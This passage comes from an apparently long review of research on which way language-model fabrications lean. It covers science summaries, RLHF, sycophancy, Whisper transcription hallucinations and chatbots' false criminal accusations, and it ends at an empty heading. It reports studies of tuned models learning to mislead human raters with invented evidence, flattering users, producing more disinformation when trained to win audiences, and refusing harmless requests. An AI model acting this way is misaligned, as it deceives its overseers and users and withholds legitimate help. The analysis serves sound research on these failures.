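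Human retellings are not a neutral standard for these tests. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) found in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* that people add more new material than ChatGPT does. A model could therefore lean in the same direction as people but show it less often because it invents less.

### Overstated findings in summaries of science

A summary of a scientific paper can make the paper's findings sound broader or narrower than they are. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. A narrow conclusion described what happened in a particular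 study.

The six newer models, tested in March 2025, summarised 100 medical abstracts, 80 with narrow conclusions and 20 with broad ones. The table shows the results for a simple request to summarise. The percentages and net leans are calculated from Peters and Chin-Yee's counts.

| Model | Narrow conclusions made broad | Broad conclusions made narrow | Net lean towards breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
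| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 (89%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 (60%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 (36%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 (33%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 (28%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 0.83 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 (18%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.65 |

All six net leans are high, but the mix of abstracts would produce a net lean of 0.6 even if a model changed both kinds of conclusion equally often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is close to that figure, and it broadened narrow conclusions at about the same rate as it narrowed broad ones. The mix clearly doesn't account for all of Llama's lean. The models in between are harder to judge because the abstracts included only 20 broad conclusions.

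All six models summarised the same abstracts, so the choice of model makes a large difference. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall, but the effect varied by model. It raised DeepSeek's count of broadened conclusions from 29 to 67 and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 14 to 8. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, which suggests that the models' most likely wording was often more faithful than the wording they sampled.

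Some of the overstatement exceeds that of human summarisers. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries of the same 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with those by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the original articles. However, these experts write for other doctors, and a university press office might be less careful.

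As with publication bias, a broader claim can be reassuring or alarming. One study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of certain extra heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Llama turned a finding that a diabetes drug had worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks into a claim that it was effective and safe. Both changes are reassuring. But ChatGPT-4 made a finding more worrying when it turned a result about participants who saw climate disinformation into a general claim that such disinformation undermines belief in climate change. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether the broader claims went beyond the source. They did not measure severity or check whether the claims were true.

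### Are fabrications more like stories?

If models fill gaps with whatever makes a good story, fabricated text should read more like a story than accurate text. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, tested this on three collections of dialogue. They trained a classifier on labelled Reddit posts to recognise stories, then scored replies from 0 to 1 by its estimated probability that each was a story.

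| Collection | Fabricated replies | Accurate replies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.102 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.097 |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.017 |

Fabricated replies were more story-like on average in all three collections, which Sui and colleagues interpret as a sign that models, like people, make sense of incomplete information by telling stories. But people wrote the FaithDial replies, so that collection is weak evidence of how models fabricate. BEGIN mixes human replies with replies from older models such as GPT-2. In HaluEval, the only collection whose fabrications all came from ChatGPT, the difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the scores were roughly normal, a random fabricated reply would be more story-like than a random accurate one only about 53% of the time. The cutoff for the most story-like quarter of replies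 was even slightly higher among accurate replies than among fabricated ones.

The choice of comparison may also have widened the gap in FaithDial. Sui and colleagues counted every reply without a hallucination label as truthful, including those labelled "generic" or "uncooperative". Replies that avoid the question are unlikely to resemble stories, so including them would make the truthful group less story-like on average even if fabrication did not make text more dramatic. A fairer comparison would match fabricated and accurate replies that contain about the same amount of information. It would also need to score severity separately, because an invented wedding anecdote can be much more story-like than an accurate sentence reporting a death.

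## Comparisons of models before and after preference tuning

Ghafouri and Ferrara suspected that training for helpfulness had led Gemini to turn anxious messages into hopeful ones. Weilnhammer and colleagues wondered whether later training had made psychiatric chatbots too cautious. Neither team could find out, because no one can tell from a finished model's answers which stage of training produced them. That requires testing the same model before and after each stage.

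### How choices become rewards

Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the pretrained "base" model learns to imitate example answers. For preference tuning, they then show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain how these choices become a training signal. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give every answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people choose one answer over the other. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is

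1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Developers then train the language model to write answers that score higher, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A penalty stops the model from changing too much from its starting version, and a number β sets the penalty's strength. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on the same choices without a separate reward model.

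The ideal end point of this training has a simple formula, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use in their analysis. Written as odds, it is

odds of A against B after tuning = odds before × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

Because β is usually well below 1, a small gap in scores can produce a large change in the odds.

Suppose a base model fills the accountant's missing years with a suspension 10% of the time and ordinary work the other 90%, matching the true rates. The raters can't check her history, and the two versions are equally well written, but 55% of raters choose the suspension because it is more interesting. The gap in scores is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is 0.1, the odds of a suspension rise by a factor of about 7.4, from 1:9 to roughly 5:6.

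| Raters who choose the suspension | Suspensions before tuning | Suspensions after tuning | Net lean after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 55% | 10% | 45% | +0.76 |
| 45% | 10% | 1.5% | −0.76 |

The taste has produced a strong lean even though 45% of the raters don't share it. If the raters could check the facts, they would mostly choose the true version, and their taste would matter much less. Real training stops short of the ideal end point, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't predict the size of the effect.

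The table also shows that preference tuning has no built-in direction. If raters favour salient answers, meaning confident, detailed, striking or flattering ones, tuning would make the biography more likely to mention a suspension or a prize. If they favour safe, pleasant and typical answers, it would make the biography more likely to mention tax returns. Both predictions can be partly right, because an answer such as "She prepared tax returns for 43 restaurants in Leeds" is confident and detailed but also dull. Evidence that tuning makes answers more confident or detailed is therefore weak evidence about their severity.

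### What raters reward when they cannot check

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two experiments with crowdworkers on what influences a text's overall rating. In the first, one group rated 900 texts for quality and another marked ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors, which take more effort to find, lowered it much less.

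In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or uncertain, and carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They thought the uncertain answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, but the careful check found fewer. Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68.

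Training on such ratings rewards a model for sounding confident and for not saying that it can't answer. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of quality. But the two models come from different companies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same models before and after tuning. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to test it.

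Across three versions of the experiment, RLHF raised people's approval rate for outputs by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but hardly changed the share that were correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after tuning, people accepted more of the wrong answers after tuning. The share accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model based on users' choices between chatbots.

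The tuned models learned to select or invent evidence for their wrong answers. Preference tuning can therefore change what a model fabricates, although Wen and colleagues measured how persuasive the fabrications were, not how severe. The invented evidence would be reassuring or alarming depending on whether the answer it supported was mild or serious.

The tuned programming model also made fewer of the errors that people commonly check for. This suggests how tuning could make errors less dramatic even if raters do not prefer dull claims. If raters are more likely to check a claim that someone was suspended than a claim that she prepared tax returns, they will catch more false suspensions, and training will leave the dull fabrications in place. Nobody appears to have measured whether raters check alarming claims more often.

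*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) examined how people read pairs of answers before choosing between them. In one example, about flavourings for beef patties, the chosen answer made the odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, and readers focused on those words. A vivid falsehood can therefore draw attention in an answer that is still chosen, but one pair doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the answer was chosen because of the claim or in spite of it.

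### Agreement with the user

Flattery is the best-studied kind of salience. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) uses a regression to find which of 23 features predict people's choices between pairs of answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs. The regression predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

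*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets and found a weaker incentive to flatter. The chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where the user was right. Counting every agreement as flattery exaggerates the problem, because some agreement is warranted, as when a user says that the earth is round.

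Neither analysis shows what happens to a model trained on the data. Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The first of three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The second measured how often it shared the user's stated opinion. The third measured how often it validated the user, avoided direct guidance or left the user's assumptions unchallenged. The table averages the results over the three models.

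| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Shares the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged. The average change across all nine was about +0.3 points. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning and the training before it had large effects. The biggest increase late in training in sharing the user's opinion came in OLMo 3's last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify and doesn't use human preferences.

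Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using an internal pattern of activity that they could strengthen or weaken to make a model more or less sycophantic. In all three models, chosen answers activated this pattern more than rejected ones, so human ratings do create an incentive for sycophancy. But supervised fine-tuning examples activated it about as much as preference data did, and there were 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples.

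This doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Larger models that had already been preference-tuned wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so the three open models may have learned a behavior from them that raters originally rewarded. The open models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. Most of its base models almost never changed an answer in response to a misleading cue, and tuning strengthened the internal direction behind such changes three- to fivefold. However, it compares base models with finished chat models, so supervised fine-tuning could explain much of the increase. The two studies disagree more about base models, which already gave way easily in Yang and colleagues' test. The studies used different cues, and base models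 often continue a conversation in strange ways, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

A model that agrees with the user can err in either direction on a severity scale, depending on whether the user is worried or hopeful. If worried people ask more medical questions, a deployed model's errors could still overstate severity overall, but the cause would be the mix of users, not a preference for severe answers.

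Researchers could also use the model copies from Yang and colleagues to test severity directly. They could ask each copy to fill in the missing years of a thousand accountants, then have people rate the severity of the invented events without knowing which training stage produced them. If suspensions became more common only after preference tuning, a likely cause would be the taste of the raters whose preferences were used in tuning. If suspensions were equally common in the base model, the likely cause would be the published text it was trained on.

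### Training to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win attention or support, as advertisers, politicians and people who post on social media try to do, whereas ordinary raters are supposed to choose the more helpful answer. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. Each model wrote two versions per source, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personal backgrounds, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and, in a second variant, on the audience's comments as well.

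GPT-4o checked 1,024 new outputs for each task. The table gives the share that it flagged before training and after the variant with comments.

| Content flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
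| Encouragement of harm in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. Some of the increases were tiny, such as the one for Qwen's sales pitches, which was about four pitches in a thousand. The largest was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. But Llama's posts became more accurate even though they won more often, so a model can be trained to win an audience without fabricating more.

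One of the examples comes closer to measuring severity than anything else in these before-and-after studies. A news article reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, had killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post gave no number, the model trained on the audience's choices gave the correct number, and the model trained on choices and comments wrote that 80 people had died. That error slightly overstates the death toll, but it may only be rounding.

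The other examples are mixed. A trained model's campaign statement attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", while the untrained model's statement only called the candidate a defender of the Constitution. The trained model's version is more alarming, but it is rhetoric and not clearly a fabricated fact. In the sales task, a trained model invented the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which is specific and persuasive but not alarming. The direction of the errors probably depends on the task, because people shopping for a watch case reward different inventions from people reading about a bombing.

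El and Zou checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This supports the idea that the simulated audience resembled a human one for sales. They did not check the audience in this way for the disinformation results, and GPT-4o labeled whether a post contained false content, not whether the falsehood made events sound worse. Rescoring the flagged death tolls, injuries and damages as above or below the figures in the articles would test the direction of these errors using the same outputs.

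### The pull towards typical answers

Zhang and colleagues start from the opposite idea, that people like familiar text because it is easy to read and seems more believable. They call this typicality bias. To look for it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people had rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. People tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability, and this held for both base models they used.

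Zhang and colleagues then add this bias to the usual account of tuning. If an answer's reward includes α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, and the answers are equally good in other respects, the ideal tuned model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability before tuning)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. They are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of how much it changes a tuned model.

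A preference for typical text can make dramatic answers more common when no single ordinary answer is as common as the dramatic one. If the accountant's biography has a 10% chance of a suspension and a 90% chance of a single ordinary job, a γ of 2 reduces suspensions to about 1.2%. But if 18 ordinary jobs share the 90% equally, as in the earlier open question about her work, the same γ raises suspensions from 10% to 18%, and a γ of 5 raises them to 64%. Reporting bias may also have already made suspensions too common in the text that determines what counts as typical.

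Zhang and colleagues' examples of typical answers are mostly mild. When they asked a model several times for a story about a bear, it kept describing an old bear walking through a misty forest. They then tried their own method, in which they ask the model for several answers and the probability of each, and one of the new stories was about a bear who worked as a tax accountant in Seattle. The method increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The tuned model could evidently still produce unusual answers, though it rarely did so in response to an ordinary request.

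The loss of variety can be extreme. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when researchers asked tuned models to pick from several options with equal probability, more than 94% of replies were the same option. In some cases, the model's odds in favour of that option were over a million to one, which no permitted temperature setting could correct. Sampling from such a model gives nearly the same result as always taking its most likely answer. For the yes-or-no question about the accountant's suspension, tuning could therefore move the net lean from 0 to −1 without changing what the model would state as the true rate.

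A model can lose most of its output variety before preference tuning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two versions of a model through the same three stages. The version trained to reason step by step lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, while the ordinary chat version lost it during DPO, a preference-tuning method. On one set of school mathematics problems, the reasoning version kept only 36% of the base model's variety after the first stage. That loss is harmless if the problems have one good solution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers that are too varied for the task, so the collapse is common but not inevitable.

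A tuned model's most frequent answer may come entirely from training after pretraining. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traces one model's recurring stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If those stories had been about embezzlement, the model might have often written about fraud instead, regardless of which subjects were most probable under the base model.

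Reward models show a similar preference for the familiar. Christian and colleagues had ten of them score every token in their vocabularies as the answer to a question, and common tokens tended to score higher than they should have. This evidence is closer to the cause than a study of finished chatbots, because preference tuning trains a chatbot to increase its reward model scores. But the finding concerns how often words are used, and a common word such as "murdered" can describe an uncommon event.

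### Pleasant stories and cautious forecasts

Christian and colleagues used reward models to rank answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one model's ranking, "love", "wonder" and "hope" were near the top and "killers" and "massacres" near the bottom. That order suits the question, so it doesn't show that reward models penalise grim facts. The models also distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones, but a negatively worded question reversed this. A reward model may therefore favour pleasant content in response to one kind of request and grim content in response to another.

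The same approach could measure the number assumed in the accountant example. A researcher would give a reward model three biographies, identical except that one mentions a suspension, one a period spent on tax returns and one a prize, and compare the scores. Repeating this with many people and professions would show whether the model gives higher scores to more severe events when nothing else differs.

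Tuned models write unusually cheerful fiction. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) compares how characters' fortunes rise and fall in stories by people and by GPT-4.

| Shape of the story | Human stories | GPT-4 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Fall, rise, then fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Gradual rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

More than half of GPT-4's stories had a fall followed by a recovery, which was also the most common shape among human stories. So GPT-4 included misfortunes but rarely ended with them. If a biography followed the same pattern, the accountant might be suspended and then cleared.

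The paper suggests RLHF as a possible reason, but has no pre-tuning version of GPT-4 for comparison. People who publish stories may also choose sadder endings than people who are simply asked for a story, which is closer to what GPT-4 was doing.

*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar bias in three chatbots' responses to 800 social media posts. ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca all expressed more willingness to share posts with positive emotions than neutral ones, and their replies were more positive than the posts, especially when the posts expressed anger or disgust. Bian and colleagues attribute this to an excess of positive emotion in the pretraining text. Vicuna and Alpaca had no RLHF of their own, which is consistent with that explanation, but both were trained on text written by OpenAI's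 tuned models and could have learned the bias from it.

*SoundnessBench* (2026) suggests that a model can be too optimistic before any tuning. It compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 327 research proposals that experts had already assessed. The base model recognised 19.0% of the weak proposals and 92.5% of the strong ones, while the tuned model recognised 19.2% and 92.8%. Both approved most of the weak proposals, so their errors were heavily skewed towards approval, and tuning made almost no difference.

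When told to judge harshly, the base model recognised 98.7% of the weak proposals but only 3.4% of the strong ones, and the tuned model recognised 89.3% and 17.2%. The instruction reversed the direction of both models' errors, somewhat less strongly in the tuned one. This is one of the few before-and-after comparisons that record the direction of errors, but it measures judgments of a proposal's quality, not an event's severity. It also covers only one model family, Qwen. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* found that a Qwen base model, unlike the other base models, followed misleading cues, so Qwen's base models may already behave more like tuned models than other base models do.

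Fine-tuning can also make a model more cautious. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) fine-tuned copies of a version of Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful or honest answers, or on all three together. The original and each copy then had $10 and could stake any part of it on a gamble that was equally likely to double the stake or lose it. The original model staked $6.98 on average. The harmless copy staked exactly $5 every time, and the copy trained on all three qualities staked $1.82.

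A lower stake shows less willingness to take a risk, not necessarily more pessimism about the outcome, because the gamble has the same expected value whatever the stake. Explicit instructions to be risk-loving only partly restored the larger stakes.

The forecasts come closer to testing what the models believe. Ouyang and colleagues had the models read transcripts of calls between companies and investors, then predict whether each company would raise or cut its spending on equipment and buildings. Scores ran from −1 for a large cut to 1 for a large increase. The original model averaged 0.124, the copy trained to be harmless averaged 0.050, and the copy trained on all three qualities averaged 0.001. Training on one quality made the forecasts predict companies' spending better, but the copy trained on all three almost always forecast zero, which predicted almost nothing.

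The most cautious copy's average near zero could mean that it fell back on the benign default of predicting little change, or that it abstained more often, because the scoring gave zero both to "no change" and to "no information is provided". Counting those two replies separately would show which it was. The training was supervised fine-tuning on at most 180 questions, which is far from the scale and method of preference tuning in commercial chatbots.

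### Harmless requests that look dangerous

Caution can also make a model overstate danger. When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, it raises a false alarm about the user's intentions. By the threshold formula, if one in a thousand people who ask a certain question intends harm, refusing all of them reduces total harm only if helping a dangerous person is more than 999 times as bad as turning away an innocent one.

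Hosking and colleagues' raters disliked refusals more than any other error, so a model trained only on ratings like theirs should refuse less often. Pressure to refuse has to come from another source, most obviously raters whom developers tell to mark down harmful answers. Christian and colleagues note that preference data often combine helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty in a single choice. They found that reward models gave low scores to mentions of groups such as Jews and Black people, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful text. A model trained on those scores might treat an innocent question about one of these groups as suspect.

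Hosking and colleagues give an example of how far the caution can go, in which a user asked how to make sloe gin, a liqueur commonly made at home by steeping berries in gin. Llama 2 13B Chat replied that this might not be legal everywhere, that some recipes could contain toxic ingredients and that safer alternatives were on sale. Command 52B gave a recipe. Under the hidden instruction to be assertive, Llama advised the user to consult a medical professional before drinking alcohol, then agreed to give a recipe too.

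Cohere had also fine-tuned Command on preference scores, so preference tuning as such can't explain the difference between the two replies. Across all the models that Hosking and colleagues tested, an instruction to sound uncertain raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. A fair test would give one model the same harmless and dangerous requests before and after tuning, to see whether it had become better at telling them apart or just refused more often.

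Llama's first reply also contains two kinds of caution that a count of refusals would not distinguish. It withholds the recipe, an action a model could take even if it correctly rated the drink as almost always safe. It also warns about toxic ingredients, which is a factual claim that exaggerates the danger of an ordinary recipe.

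## What deployed systems invent

Most tests of error direction depend on someone's judgement of the right answer. Speech transcription is easier to check when nobody is speaking, because the correct transcript is empty and any words in it are invented. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, sometimes fills pauses with made-up sentences, which makes it an unusually clear case of fabrication in a widely used system.

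### Whisper and pauses in speech

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) transcribed 13,140 short recordings with Whisper in April and May 2023. The recordings came from interviews in which 437 people, some with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke), talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. In 187 of the recordings (1.4%), Whisper added phrases or sentences that nobody had said. It added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller" after a remark about calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, and "Thank you for watching!" after a remark about Cinderella dancing with the prince.

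Each recording went through Whisper at least twice, and the 187 recordings produced 312 transcripts with invented text. Koenecke and colleagues sorted this text by the harm it might do.

| Type of harm | Share of the 312 transcripts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetuation of violence | 19% | Violence or death, sexual innuendo, demographic stereotypes |
| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Made-up names, places, relationships and health conditions |
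| False authority | 8% | The language of YouTubers and newscasters, thanks to viewers, website links |
| At least one of these | 38% | |

The 38% figure, which later papers often repeat, counts mild inventions along with dramatic ones. It includes the thanks to viewers and the sentence "That's my daughter," which was counted as a made-up relationship. The violence category also covers innuendo and stereotypes, so the share of transcripts with invented violence or death was probably well below 19%. The other 62% fit none of the categories, and some only repeated the same few words.

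The violent inventions do not by themselves show that Whisper leans towards violence, even though a few per cent may seem high for people retelling Cinderella. An empty transcript is at the bottom of any severity scale, so the floor effect applies to every invention. To show a lean, a researcher would have to compare the inventions with a reference distribution, such as how often violence appears in Whisper's training transcripts, which OpenAI has not made public.

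Pauses seem to be one trigger for invented text. Non-vocal sound took up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia, and Whisper invented text in 1.7% of them. For the other speakers, the figures were 15% and 1.2%. Recordings with a larger non-vocal share were also more likely to produce inventions after accounting for aphasia and other differences between speakers. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, explains that Whisper writes its transcript using a language model guided by the audio. When the audio contains little evidence of speech, the model writes whatever text is likely under its prior.

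Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies and found no comparable inventions. This comparison is biased against Whisper because they had chosen the recordings for Whisper's failures, and another system might fail on different ones. Zolkepli found a similar pattern between versions of Whisper. Among clips chosen because one version got stuck repeating itself, another version did so on only 17.2%.

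### Stock phrases over noise

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, tested a later version of Whisper on 301,317 audio files without speech, including noises, animal sounds and silence. The model wrote words for 40.3% of them.

| Invented text | Share of all inventions |
|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.8% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.3% |
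| "so" | 3.8% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.6% |
| "oh my god" | 0.7% |
| "i'm not sure what i'm doing here" | 0.5% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.5% |

The ten most common outputs made up just over half of all inventions, and nearly all of them were bland. Barański and colleagues also found offensive lines, including an obscene threat, but did not count them. About a third of the inventions appeared only once, and most of the violent lines may be among these. Scoring a random sample of the one-off inventions for severity would show how common violence is among them.

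Barański and colleagues attribute the stock phrases largely to training on video transcripts. The credit line for Amara, a subtitling platform, is strong evidence for this explanation, since people rarely say it aloud. Subtitlers often put credits and thanks over closing music, so Whisper may have learned to produce those words for sound without speech. Koenecke and colleagues offer weaker evidence, citing reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos. Those reports don't show what Whisper was trained on.

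The sound in a file had a limited effect on the words invented. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended files to a new length, no more than 31% of the inventions matched the original file's text. But animal noises sometimes produced words such as "meow" or "woof". Stock phrases also appear in other languages. Gaido, Papi and colleagues (2024) noticed in *MOSEL*, a collection of European speech data, that Whisper sometimes transcribed entire Czech or Lithuanian segments as the single word for "thank you", though in some cases the speaker had really said it. Zolkepli lists a Russian phrase meaning "to be continued" and a Malay one meaning "thank you for watching".

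In Zolkepli's own test, two versions of Whisper wrote something for every one of 4,421 real clips without speech. The whole output was a stock phrase from a list of about 41,000 for 53.6% of the clips with one version and 72.1% with a faster one. This doesn't mean Whisper always fails on such audio, because the test used only clips on which a model had already failed.

The decoding rule also affects what Whisper invents. Whisper can build a single transcript one piece at a time, or it can keep several candidates open and choose the most probable, a method called beam search. Barański and colleagues compared the two on speech with noise added before or after it. Stock phrases, such as thanks and credits, appeared in about 5% of transcripts with one candidate and about 15% with five. Because beam search finds more probable text, this increase is expected if these phrases dominate Whisper's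 prior for audio without speech.

The two main studies differ partly because of how Koenecke and colleagues found inventions. They looked for recordings whose two transcripts disagreed, because they expected Whisper to invent something different each time. This method would miss an invented "thank you" that appeared in both transcripts, so it favoured one-off inventions over stock phrases. They acknowledge that they probably undercounted inventions for this reason.

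Koenecke and colleagues' recordings also differed in that they contained speech, which gave Whisper something to continue. When one speaker said to pick up bread and peanut butter, Whisper invented a different recipe in each of the two runs. A recording of wind or an engine has no words to continue, so the most common phrase for such audio is a better guess. Whisper's inventions over noise are therefore mostly polite and dull, while those that follow speech are more varied and sometimes violent. Any single measure of how dramatic its inventions are would depend heavily on how much of the audio contained speech.

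### False news alerts

In late 2024, Apple introduced an iPhone feature that used a language model to shorten notifications, including news alerts, and some of the summaries reported events that had not happened. In December, an alert under the BBC's name falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. An earlier alert summarized a *New York Times* report about an international arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as saying that he had been arrested. Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025 after complaints from the BBC and others.

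Pressure to shorten is a likely mechanism. "Netanyahu arrested" is shorter than any accurate description of a warrant that nobody had carried out. The feature also combined several alerts into one, which makes it easier to attach a detail from one story to a person in another. Neither mechanism requires a preference for bad news. Two further false alerts from January 2025 support this point, since neither was alarming. One said before the final that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship, and the other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

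News alerts are also unlikely to reveal dull inventions, because editors mostly send them about major events. If a model confuses two details in a story about a murder suspect, the result will probably involve violence whatever the model's prior. A fair test would have the model shorten equal numbers of alerts about serious and minor events, then count how many errors made the event sound worse than in the original report and how many made it sound milder.

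### People falsely described as criminals

False accusations are among the most harmful fabrications in written text. In 2024, Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had reported on criminal trials for many years, asked Microsoft's Copilot about himself. Copilot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a fraudster who preyed on widows, all details from cases he had covered. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely described the Australian mayor Brian Hood as having gone to prison over a bribery scandal he had helped to expose.

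The model probably confused Bernklau's role. His name appeared beside descriptions of crimes in many articles, so a model could learn to associate him strongly with the crimes without learning that he was the reporter. The models that Kauf and colleagues tested had similar trouble with who did what to whom. If this explanation is right, a model would be more likely to invent a suspension for an accountant who investigated fraud for the regulator than for one who spent her career on tax returns.

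When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no public connection to any crime, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill a third. The answer included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children, according to noyb, the privacy organisation that filed a complaint on his behalf in 2025. Role confusion doesn't obviously explain this error.

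One possible explanation is reporting bias. Articles that name a private person along with their town and children are often about a crime or an accident. The question may also have contributed, because "Who is this person?" suggests that the person is known for something, and a model that doesn't abstain has to supply a reason. But an invented prize would have answered the question just as well, so the wording doesn't explain why ChatGPT invented a murder. Asking the same question about thousands of private people would show whether invented crimes outnumber invented achievements. The published complaints can't show this, because someone whom a chatbot falsely credits with a prize has little reason to complain.

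### A false tip about a murder

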